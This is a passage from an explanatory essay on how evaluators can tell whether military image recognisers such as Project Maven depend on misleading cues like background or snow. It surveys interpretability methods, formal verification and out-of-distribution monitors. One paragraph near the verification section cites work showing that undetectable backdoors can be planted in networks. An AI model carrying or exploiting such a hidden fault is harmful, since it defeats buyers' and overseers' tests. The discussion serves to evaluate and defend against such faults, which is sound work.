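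The opposing-team test succeeded because one day of tricks exposed a gap in the data collected over six days of walking. DARPA told Business Insider (*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023) that the system was an early prototype and that the next experiment "exceeded expectations" in a far more challenging environment, but it gave no figures. Scharre has also said that the result doesn't indicate what such systems could do by 2023.

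### Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video automatically, and grew into the Maven Smart System, which US commands now use to find and select targets. Its best-known accuracy figure comes from evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. As of 2024, Maven identified 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%, according to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks. Because these figures compare software with people under unspecified conditions, they are not evidence that Maven learned a shortcut or that its accuracy drops when conditions change. The article adds that there are no newer public figures and the Pentagon has no independent means of measuring whether the gap has closed. A paper republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) argues more broadly that the department does not appear to be developing the tools to assess the accuracy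 of military AI systematically, let alone predict it.

The evidence about changed conditions comes mainly from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who interviewed many of the people who built and used Maven. She told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book, puts their earlier accuracy at 70% in Afghanistan, where people walked across dusty yellow ground instead of in front of green jungle.

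No other military case so closely resembles the tank story. The networks may have learned to rely on yellow ground, but Manson says that the objects were different too. A network that ignored the ground might still have failed on unfamiliar vehicles, or on people half hidden by leaves. Maven's testers could have separated these explanations by pasting objects from Afghanistan onto Philippine backgrounds. Manson describes no such test, so on the public evidence the change of background is a plausible but unproven cause of the large drop.

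In Ukraine in 2022, according to Manson, the algorithms couldn't recognise tanks, tell intact tanks from ones with their turrets blown off, or recognise objects in snow. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The team then gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms, after which the scores began to recover. Manson told The Wire China that this took time, but on the podcast *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) she spoke of retraining overnight. Both accounts can be true if each round of retraining took a night and the recovery took many rounds.

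The recovery shows that the earlier training data lacked something, but not what the networks had been relying on. New pictures would help both a network that had learned the colour of the desert and one that had learned vehicles properly but had never seen snow on them. Training on pictures of one column of tanks could even teach a new shortcut, that tanks stand in line on roads. Manson also told The Wire China that the team had trouble comparing the algorithms with people because it had no human baseline. Without one for snow, nobody can say how much worse an analyst would also have done.

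Maven's training labels were another weakness. The first labellers were military volunteers whose work was inconsistent, and some got so fed up that they wrote expletives on the images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* found that poor labels are one of the conditions under which models that score better on familiar data can score worse on shifted data. Manson reports nothing that would show whether this happened to Maven.

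### Drones, and failures with other causes

Reports of AI guidance on drones in Ukraine are less precise. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Ukraine’s AI Drones Aren’t a Breakthrough Yet*, Ukrainian soldiers interviewed in mid-2025 said that AI targeting struggled in hills and forests and worked best on flat, open ground. A network that had learned open ground as a cue could produce this pattern, but so could a sound network whose target keeps disappearing behind trees. The article relies on the soldiers' accounts and gives no accuracy figures for either kind of terrain. It also lists poor cameras, moving targets and inconsistent software among the problems. One soldier said he would rather have three standard drones than one with AI, and cost keeps many AI drones off the battlefield.

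In the March 2026 podcast, Manson said that automatic target recognition had not succeeded on the American drones she had investigated. Most of the reasons she gave were organisational. Fitting the algorithms to many different drones was difficult, deliveries were late, and companies preferred their own software to Maven's. Some of the algorithms could recognise a Chinese destroyer, and Maven's developers demonstrated this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. She told The Wire China that even a drop of spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt tracking. A second camera would help, whatever cue the network uses to recognise its target.

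NPR reported that a preliminary military investigation found that outdated intelligence probably caused the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. On present evidence, the strike belongs with the failures caused by stale data. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a role, and the Pentagon was still investigating whether Maven was involved.

Well-documented successes in new conditions are harder to find than failures, perhaps because reporters have little reason to write about a recogniser that keeps working. Maven did well in one direct comparison with a human analyst. The analyst, watching video before a drone strike, took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it found him in less than a second. But *Point, click, destroy*, which reports the comparison, doesn't say that the scene was new to the software. The clearest measured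 success comes from a civilian system, the hospital task. Some networks that scored 95% on familiar tissue also scored about 95% on tissue from the new hospital, while others with the same score on familiar tissue did no better than guessing. Miller and colleagues could tell them apart because they had labelled images from the new hospital.

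## Looking inside the network for the cue it uses

Evaluators who have no images from the new condition can still examine the network. They can read every weight and record every intermediate number the network calculates for any picture they feed in. If they could tell from those numbers which cue the network uses, they could reject a System B before anyone used it in snow.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of a picture by its influence on the network's answer. Many methods start from the gradient, which measures how much the score $S$ for an answer would change if one input changed slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives that input's contribution:

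$$c_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the two-cue model, $S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, so the gradient for each cue is its weight. With weights of (1, 3) and a tank picture whose cues are (1, 3), the vehicle contributes 1 × 1 = 1 and the background contributes 3 × 3 = 9, or 90% of the score. An evaluator can learn this from an ordinary picture that the model classifies correctly.

In a deep network the gradient varies from point to point, and it can be close to zero when the network is very confident. A method called integrated gradients averages it along a path from a baseline picture $b$, which stands for "nothing there", to the real picture:

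$$c_i = (x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

The result depends on the baseline. With a baseline of zero, the vehicle again contributes 1 and the background 9. But if the evaluator uses a picture of empty, muddy ground with cues of (0, 3) as the baseline, the background contributes (3 − 3) × 3 = 0, and the output seems to depend only on the vehicle.

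Other maps need no gradients. Belloni and colleagues rotated and shifted radar images so that the vehicles lined up, then slid a small black square across them, five pixels at a time. At each position, they recorded how many images the network still got right. The top of the vehicle and the parts facing the radar mattered a great deal. A small square works well for a cue that sits in one place, but it can easily miss one like clutter, because covering one patch of ground leaves the rest visible.

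*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* describes how Heiligers and Huizing used heat maps to find a shortcut in a military radar classifier with 97.6% accuracy. Their method, Grad-CAM, marks the image regions whose features in a late layer raise the classifier's score. They found that the classifier relied on background clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. They also reported 97.2% accuracy from images of the vehicle alone, so the clutter was hardly needed for high accuracy.

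However, *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* also used Grad-CAM on the same collection of images and found no role for clutter. The two networks may have differed, or the researchers may have read their maps differently, and heat maps alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Maps that hardly depend on the network

Researchers once judged heat maps largely by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and made a new map at each step. This destroys what a network has learned, so a useful map should change a lot.

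Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed when layers of the network were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network.

Maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, because both methods multiply by the picture itself. But the signs of the maps' values, which separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it, stopped matching the original map almost as soon as the top layers were random. An evaluator judging by eye could have accepted a map of a network that had lost its training.

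*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed part of this, finding that the outcome depends on the task. It used pictures built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then marked the right object, and its maps clearly differed from those of a random network. So a method that fails the 2018 test may still be useful for some tasks. Passing the test shows only that a method responds to the weights.

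### Testing for a named concept

A bright patch over a tank might mean that the network uses the tank's shape, its paint or its brightness. Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, can help separate these by testing one concept at a time. An evaluator collects pictures with the concept, such as snow, and pictures without it, and records one layer's activity for both. A simple classifier finds the direction in which the two sets of activity differ. The evaluator then calculates, for each of a set of tank pictures, whether a small push in that direction would raise the "tank" score. The TCAV score is the share of those pictures for which the push would raise the "tank" score.

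In the two-cue model, a push toward either cue always raises the model's score, so the vehicle and the background would both get a TCAV score of 100%. TCAV counts how often a concept raises the model's score, not by how much, so an evaluator would need the two cues' contributions, 1 and 9, to see which cue dominates. The evaluator also has to think of testing the background.

### Whether people notice the shortcut

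An explanation helps a buyer only if somebody looks at it and draws the right conclusion. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that makes many altered copies of an input, records the classifier's answers, and fits a simple model of which parts of the input mattered. To test LIME on people, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did.

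Researchers showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course ten predictions from a classifier that labelled pictures as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing which parts of each picture had influenced the predictions, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The test was small, and it was fairly easy because snow is large, visible and familiar, and the two mistakes had already led almost half the students to consider it. Evaluators of a system with a perfect record would have no mistakes to give them such a hint.

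Another experiment in the same paper is closer to the problem of telling A from B. Two classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. One could use accidental features such as authors' names, while the researchers had removed many of these from the other's training data. The original classifier scored higher than the cleaned one on held-out posts (94.0% to 88.6%) but lower on web pages collected elsewhere (57.3% to 69.0%). People with no expertise in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers' decisions on a handful of posts, and were good at picking the one that worked better on the web pages. They did this without any data from those pages, though it helped that the suspicious cues were words they could read.

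In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the user doesn't suspect the cue. They planted one of three marks in the training pictures of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on the mark if adding it to other pictures switched the answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

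When the researchers fed in X-rays with the tag, the heat maps of the tag-reliant network marked it. On a scale where 1 means identical images, their similarity to a map of the tag alone was 0.65 to 0.81 in one of the X-ray tasks. But the normal network's maps also resembled the tag-only map, at 0.46 to 0.61, even though that network ignored the tag. On X-rays without a tag, no map could mark it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it had trouble detecting the blur. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, its results didn't distinguish the faulty network from the normal one.

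Then 200people rated a dog-breed classifier from 1 (definitely don't recommend it) to 5 (definitely recommend it). About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned some of the 200 about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
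| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made unwarned people slightly more doubtful of the shortcut network, but not enough to reject it (their median was 3). Only people who had both the warning and the TCAV results rejected it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) introduced a measure that works across different kinds of explanation, and argued that some of them may be able to reveal an unsuspected shortcut. The measure compares networks known to have the shortcut with networks known to be free of it, and a buyer with one recogniser doesn't have both.

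### Breaking the activity into readable features

These studies tested the tools available at the time. Much recent work tries to list the concepts inside a network without anyone having to name them beforehand. A network's individual units are hard to interpret because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, a small extra network trained on the activity of one layer, rewrites that activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input.

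Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a common version. If $x$ is the layer's activity, the features $z$ and the reconstruction $\hat x$ are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights to make $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. A person or a language model then looks at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and names the feature, for example "snow".

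The method has had some poor results. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation on 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, in which classifiers built on these features did no better than those built on the raw activity. They argue that such tests supply the concept beforehand, while the real advantage of sparse autoencoders is finding concepts that nobody supplied. An evaluator cares most about finding these unsupplied concepts.

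The evidence from images is encouraging but limited. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recovered known object categories and animal body parts from a large pretrained network without using labels for them, but leaves the search for new findings to future work. *BlueGlass* (2025) applied the method to Grounding DINO, a pretrained object detector, and found a feature that responds strongly to hands, which the paper calls a spurious correlation. A feature for hands is harmless unless the detector reports an object because a hand is nearby, and a list of features can't show whether that happens.

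A readable feature may also depend less on the network than it seems to, so features that look meaningful are weak evidence about what the network does. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed part of the autoencoder at random values and trained only the rest. Classifiers that used five features at a time to detect a concept did only 3% to 8% worse with these partly random autoencoders than with fully trained ones.

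### Finding cues that nobody suspected

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) has one of the best examples of these methods finding a shortcut without a hint. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues used PubMedCLIP, a medical image network pretrained on a very large collection, to build a detector of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The detector scored 88.6% overall. To see why the pretrained network treated two scans as similar, they traced the similarity back to pairs of details, one in each scan. For scans of COVID patients, the matching details included text printed on both images.

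This analysis didn't require knowing where each scan came from. Calculating accuracy separately for each source revealed errors that weren't apparent from the overall score. The detector got every scan from one source right, but on the more varied source it wrongly reported COVID in 40% of the scans without it.

Kauffmann and colleagues also found a cue that people can't easily see, in a simple detector of factory defects that compares each picture with pictures of good products. An ordinary heat map mostly marked the real defects but also marked some of the background. When the researchers separated the explanation by level of detail, they found that the background's contribution came from very fine detail. So they tested the detector on pictures resized with a better method, which smooths such detail away, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. Few testers would have expected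 trouble, because the picture quality had improved.

Large pretrained networks contain many traces of this kind. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, trained simple classifiers to read facts about the camera and the image file from the internal features of 47 networks. Using features from networks trained to match pictures with text, the classifiers could identify the level of JPEG compression, out of six levels, more than 80% of the time. Even with 95% of each photograph masked out, they identified the camera's maker more than 20% of the time for all of these networks, where guessing would give 11%. The researchers also altered the compression of labelled example pictures so that it pointed towards the right class or a wrong one. This changed how often the networks' features led to the right class, so the traces affected the answers.

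Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, showed where this sensitivity comes from. They recompressed a large photograph collection so that compression predicted the label, varied the strength of that link, and trained networks on the different versions. The stronger the link, the more the networks relied on compression, and when it was very strong, they became worse at recognising ordinary photographs. A heat map would help little here, because the compression trace is spread over the whole picture and means nothing to a person. A military collection would carry the same risk if the pictures of each vehicle type came from a different camera.

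Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, automated the search for shortcuts in vision transformers, a common design for large image networks. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder that also gives how strongly features in different layers are linked. Their program looks for features that are strongly linked to a class but seldom appear in reference photographs of it. In a network trained on ImageNet, it picked out graffiti as a shortcut for freight cars and bird feeders as a shortcut for hummingbirds. Earlier researchers had already found both, but the program found them without that information.

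The program can miss a misleading cue in a weapon system because it treats any feature as legitimate if that feature is strongly linked to the class and often appears with it. If every available photograph of a tank shows churned mud, the program will count the mud as part of what makes something a tank.

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, looked for signs that a network uses a shortcut, without trying to identify the cue. They treated the network's units as points that lie close together when their activity rises and falls together, then looked for loops among the points. They trained 70 networks on ordinary photographs and 70 on each of six versions with faint planted patterns. The loops in the networks trained on ordinary photographs differed clearly from those in the others. An evaluator could treat such a difference as a warning sign, but would first need networks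 for the same task that were known to be sound.

### Removing a feature and watching the output

Evaluators can test whether an answer depends on a feature by switching the feature off inside the network, or replacing it with its average value, and seeing what changes. They have to check the score as well as the answer, because removing the background in the two-cue model cuts the score from 10 to 1 but leaves the answer right.

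Chen and colleagues used such interventions to check their links between features. They averaged out the ten features with the strongest links to each of 50 classes. This lowered the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used network trained on pictures and captions, from 60% to 22%. Averaging out random features did not lower it.

They also used an intervention to repair a classifier built on CLIP, which recognised only 48% of waterbirds photographed on land. They compared the features it used on land backgrounds with those it used on water, and averaged out those not common to both. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. When they instead removed the same number of randomly chosen active features, accuracy on waterbirds on land fell to 22%, so the gain came from the choice of features. But they had to sort the training pictures by background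 first, which required already knowing the cue.

### When another cue takes over

Even if the evaluators do all this and find that a recogniser uses the vehicle in every picture they have, snow could still bring in a cue that played no part in those pictures. Suppose we add a third cue, $x_3$, to the two-cue model, where $x_3$ measures snow and is zero throughout the development data. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so $w_3$ stays at its random starting value.

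Suppose two copies have both learned to ignore the background. One has weights (10, 0, 0.1) and the other has weights (10, 0, −4). On any tank picture in the development data, both score 10, all of it from the vehicle. Their heat maps based on contributions are identical, and removing the snow cue doesn't change either score. In a snowy picture with $x_3 = 3$, the first copy scores 10.3 and the second scores 10 − 12 = −2, so the second misses the tank. The first copy is therefore a System A and the second a System B, although both use the intended cue.

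In a model with three weights, anyone could read the −4. A real network has millions of weights, and none is labelled "snow". Chen and colleagues come closer than most to reading the weights directly, but they multiply each link by how often its two features are active together in the reference pictures. If the snow feature and the tank feature are never active together, the result is zero, however strong the link. The correction is justified, though. Without it, removing the ten top-ranked features lowered CLIP's accuracy only to 48%, because many strong links join features that seldom occur together and have little effect on ordinary pictures.

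Reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can also change its reliance on others. Stojnić and colleagues cite earlier work in which reliance on the others increased, but in their own results, a correction trained against compression traces also made several pretrained networks less sensitive to resizing and to the type of camera. Correcting for one camera or file trace therefore seems to reduce reliance on others, but there is little reason to expect the same of mud and snow.

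A concept test can partly make up for the missing pictures. An evaluator can find the direction for snow from ordinary photographs of snowy fields, then take a summer picture of a tank and push the network's activity in that direction. In the three-cue model, the push would lower the second copy's score and expose the −4 without any photograph of a tank in snow. The evaluator still has to think of testing for snow, however, and in a deep network the effect of a small push may not predict the effect of a whole field of snow.

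## Mathematical proofs about a network's behaviour

Formal verification covers every input in a region at once, whereas pushing a network's activity towards snow tests one change at a time. An engineer states a property, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the property holds throughout the region or to find an input that breaks it. The region can include pictures that nobody has taken, so in principle a proof could show how a recogniser behaves in snow before anyone has photographed a tank in it.

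*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the general form of the problem. If $f$ is the network, $X$ the set of inputs that the claim covers and $Y$ the set of acceptable outputs, the verifier has to decide whether

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X .$$

For images, the usual property is that small changes leave the answer the same. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, write it in roughly this way. If the network gives picture $x$ the label $c$, and $F_j$ is its score for label $j$, then

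$$F_c(x') > F_j(x') \quad \text{for every } j \neq c \text{ and every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

The distance here is the largest change in any one pixel. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, $\varepsilon = 2$ lets every pixel change by up to two steps at the same time.

### Passing bounds through the layers

The verifier starts with a lowest and a highest value for each input and works out the same two bounds for each unit in the next layer. For a weighted sum of inputs with lower bounds $l_i$ and upper bounds $u_i$, the lowest possible value is

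$$\sum_{w_i>0} w_i\,l_i + \sum_{w_i<0} w_i\,u_i ,$$

and swapping $l_i$ and $u_i$ gives the highest. Where a unit replaces negative values with zero, the verifier does the same to both bounds. It continues to the last layer. If the lowest score for the right label is above the highest score for every other label, the property holds.

These bounds always contain the true output but can be too wide. Suppose an input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, one unit computes $\max(0, x)$, another computes $\max(0, -x)$, and the output is their sum. Each unit can reach 1, so the calculated upper bound is 2. But the two units can't both be positive, so the output never exceeds 1. To prove that it stays below 1.5, the verifier splits the problem into $x \ge 0$ and $x < 0$. In each case one unit is zero, so the bound drops to 1.

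Each further split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such units could need $2^{300}$ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found in *Reluplex* that far fewer were usually needed. After their program had split on about a tenth of the units, the bounds often settled all the others.

### A larger guarantee for the worse classifier

In the two-cue example, the bounds fit on one line. Changing each cue by up to $\varepsilon$ lowers the score $s$ of a tank picture by at most $\varepsilon(|w_1|+|w_2|)$, so the answer can't change while $\varepsilon$ is below

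$$r = \frac{s}{|w_1|+|w_2|} .$$

The classifier that relies mainly on the background has weights (1, 3) and a score of 10, so $r = 10/4 = 2.5$. The classifier that uses only the vehicle has weights (1, 0) and a score of 1, so $r = 1$. A buyer who chose the larger guarantee would get the worse classifier. Reversing the background moves that cue from 3 to −3, a distance of 6, so neither guarantee covers this change, which makes only the first classifier fail.

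The larger guarantee also covers pictures that should get a different answer. An empty muddy field has cues of (−1, 3), which is 2 away from the tank picture's (1, 3), so the proof guarantees that the first classifier will call the empty field a tank. The proof is correct, but the engineer chose the wrong property to prove.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found the same fault in a real classifier of handwritten digits. For 87% of the test images, the classifier's answer was correct and was proven not to change if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. The researchers altered digits within that limit, by program and by hand, to try to make people read them as different digits. The classifier's answers matched people's on 60% of the digits altered by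 program and 12% of those altered by hand.

An engineer could object that the ranking depends on the units. If the background cue is measured in units of its usual strength, which is 3, both classifiers have a guarantee of 1. That removes the false advantage, but the engineer still can't use the proof to tell the classifiers apart.

A better choice of region can tell the two classifiers apart. One such region fixes the vehicle cue at 1 and lets the background take any value from −3 to 3. The vehicle classifier's score is 1 throughout this region, so the verifier proves that it always answers "tank" there. The other classifier's score falls as low as −8, and the verifier returns the reversed background as a counterexample.

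The same approach works on the earlier pair with a hidden snow weight, (10, 0, 0.1) and (10, 0, −4). If the snow cue may range from 0 to 3, the first copy's score never drops below 10, while the second's can fall to −2. The verifier finds this fault without any pictures of snow, but it needs an input that measures snow, and a camera supplies only pixels.

### Collision avoidance

The best-known proofs concern networks whose inputs have a physical meaning. The ACAS Xu system advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its original design used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, and engineers explored replacing this with 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five possible answers are "clear of conflict" and a weak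 or strong turn to either side. An engineer can describe an aircraft that is near and approaching from the left as ranges of the five inputs, and require the answer "strong right".

Katz and colleagues checked ten such properties on prototype networks. One limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Their program took about four and a half days to prove this for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice in similar conditions, failed on 35 networks. This turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The engineers' first version of the requirement was therefore too strict, even though the networks have only five meaningful inputs.

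Verifiers have become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs each settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. The winning program took about two seconds for many of the proofs.

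Good advice at each moment doesn't guarantee a safe flight, because the aircraft keeps moving and the advice keeps changing. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whole encounters. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, started from every possible near-collision, and worked backwards second by second to see whether an ordinary encounter could lead there. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder flying in a straight line. They still found collisions, and confirmed that these also happened with the original networks without rounding. With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, they could prove the rounded version safe. A buyer could write such a speed limit into the operating envelope, but the proof would still depend on perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight.

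### How large a network a verifier can handle

The smallest networks in the 2026 competition had about a hundred weights, and the largest, a photograph classifier called VGG16, had 138 million. The best program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, including all 18 about VGG16. The second-place program settled 3,108, and researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with an AI coding tool.

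Network size is therefore less of an obstacle than it was, but the proofs usually cover only tiny changes to the input. One set of questions is about whether a robot's classifier keeps its answer when its camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another set, about traffic signs, pixels could change by between 1 and 15 brightness steps. No program proved any of the 45 properties in that set, and the best one found counterexamples to 36. Snow on a dark hull would change many pixels by far more than 15 steps.

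Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. The table gives results from the competition report for three such networks. The last column counts a test image only if the network gets it right and the verifier proves that no permitted change to the image alters the answer.

| Image collection | Permitted change per colour value (scale of 0 to 255) | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy with proof |
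|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in only ten classes, raising the limit from 2 steps to 8 lowers ordinary accuracy by about 26 percentage points. An army would hardly accept that loss in return for a proof about such faint changes.

A proof may also not hold on the computer in the weapon. Verifiers usually assume exact arithmetic, while hardware rounds numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently depending on the order and precision of the calculations, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for them. Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. In the longer term,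 the organisers aim to require each program to output a proof that others can check.

### Nobody can write "tank" as a formula

Even a perfect verifier needs a property to prove. A recogniser should answer "tank" for every picture of a tank and for no other picture, but nobody can write that condition as a formula over pixels, a difficulty known as the specification problem. "Civilian" is even harder to specify, because it can depend on what a person is doing as well as on how they look. *Generate and Verify* (2020) states that most of the desirable properties of systems that interpret images cannot be formally specified.

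Engineers turn to machine learning because they can't write down a precise definition, but they then need that definition to verify the result. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. Geng and colleagues argue that writing the definition would be no easier than programming a solution directly. For example, an army that had a formula for recognising tanks could use it instead of the network.

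Researchers have mostly avoided the problem by proving that a network's answers stay the same for pictures close to known ones, as *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) noted. But a new picture of a tank is seldom close to an old one, pixel by pixel. In an experiment by Geng and colleagues on handwritten digits, none of the test images fell within the regions around the training images that a verifier could certify.

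A better measure of distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a correct one is as hard as the original task. If a measure always placed pictures of tanks closer to one another than to any other picture, anyone could solve the task of recognising tanks by looking up the nearest labelled example.

Geng and colleagues propose describing the region by the network's own activity. They look for units that are on, or off, for nearly all the training images of one digit, then prove that any input producing this pattern gets that digit's label. The patterns covered up to 84% of the test images. The method is weak at finding shortcuts because the pattern comes from the network being examined. If a recogniser responds to mud, the pattern for "tank" may be its response to mud, and the proof would still succeed.

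Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network so that the inputs are meaningful again. *Generate and Verify* proves properties over the generator's settings, such as an object's position, instead of over raw pixels. The 2026 competition included a network of this kind, which steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. A generator turns the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers representing other variation into the image the network steers from. Several verifiers proved 59 of the 60 claims about the steering and found a counterexample to the other. If a generator could draw snow, a buyer could ask for a proof covering every depth of it, but as with any simulated test, the result would apply only to the generated images.

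*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second trained network in place of the missing formula. To state a property about stop signs, engineers train another network to recognise them and refer to its output in the property. The paper warns that the second network needs different training data from the first, to avoid systematic errors. If the tanks in both sets of training data stand on churned mud, the proof may show only that the two networks rely on the same shortcut, such as detecting mud instead of tanks.

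Engineers can also prove limits on the controller around the recogniser without proving anything about the recogniser itself. For example, a drone's flight software might block any command that would take it outside a set area. Engineers can try to prove that the drone stays inside whatever the recogniser outputs, because position and speed are numbers with a clear meaning. Verifiers can also handle small learned controllers. In the competition, the best two settled all 80 questions about whether a learned controller keeps a simulated quadcopter stable, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. Engineers could combine a proven limit with a switch to a backup controller. The limit restricts where a drone can do harm, but it can't show that a vehicle the drone strikes inside the area is a tank and not a bus.

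All these methods look for accidental faults. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, somebody can hide a fault in a network so that no efficient test can detect it. A buyer who fears sabotage therefore also has to control who trains the network and how.

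## Monitors that flag an unfamiliar situation

Tests, inspection and proofs are all attempts to tell a System A from a System B before anyone uses it. An armed force could instead use the system without knowing which it is and add a monitor, a second program that runs alongside the recogniser and raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the development data. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection. If the alarm sounds at the first snowy picture, a System B does no harm in snow, even if nobody tested it there.

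### Scores, thresholds and backups

A monitor starts by giving each input a score for how familiar it looks. The simplest score is the network's own confidence. Most classifiers calculate a probability for each label, and the monitor takes the largest:

$$s(x) = \max_c\, p(c \mid x).$$

A low score means the network is unsure, and the monitor treats this as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this score is still competitive with more elaborate ones.

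Other monitors measure how far a new picture's features are from those of the training pictures. Features are the numbers that the last layer before the answer produces for each picture. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues at US Navy and Air Force laboratories tried this on radar images of vehicles. They treated each picture's features as a vector and scaled all the vectors to the same length. They then measured the distance from each reference picture to its nearest neighbour, and set the threshold at the distance that 99% of the reference pictures stayed within. The monitor flagged any new picture whose nearest neighbour was farther away than that.

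The engineers choose the threshold. A stricter one catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms. In published comparisons, researchers usually set it so the monitor accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

After an alarm, the weapon needs a fallback. It may ask an operator, refuse to engage, or switch to a simpler program. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a standard design with a capable but unproven controller, a simple safe one, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller doesn't have to do the same job as the capable one. Engineers can sometimes prove limits on the safe controller's behaviour. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* gives the example of the US Air Force's Global Hawk surveillance drone, which lands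 itself at an emergency airfield when it loses its link to its operators.

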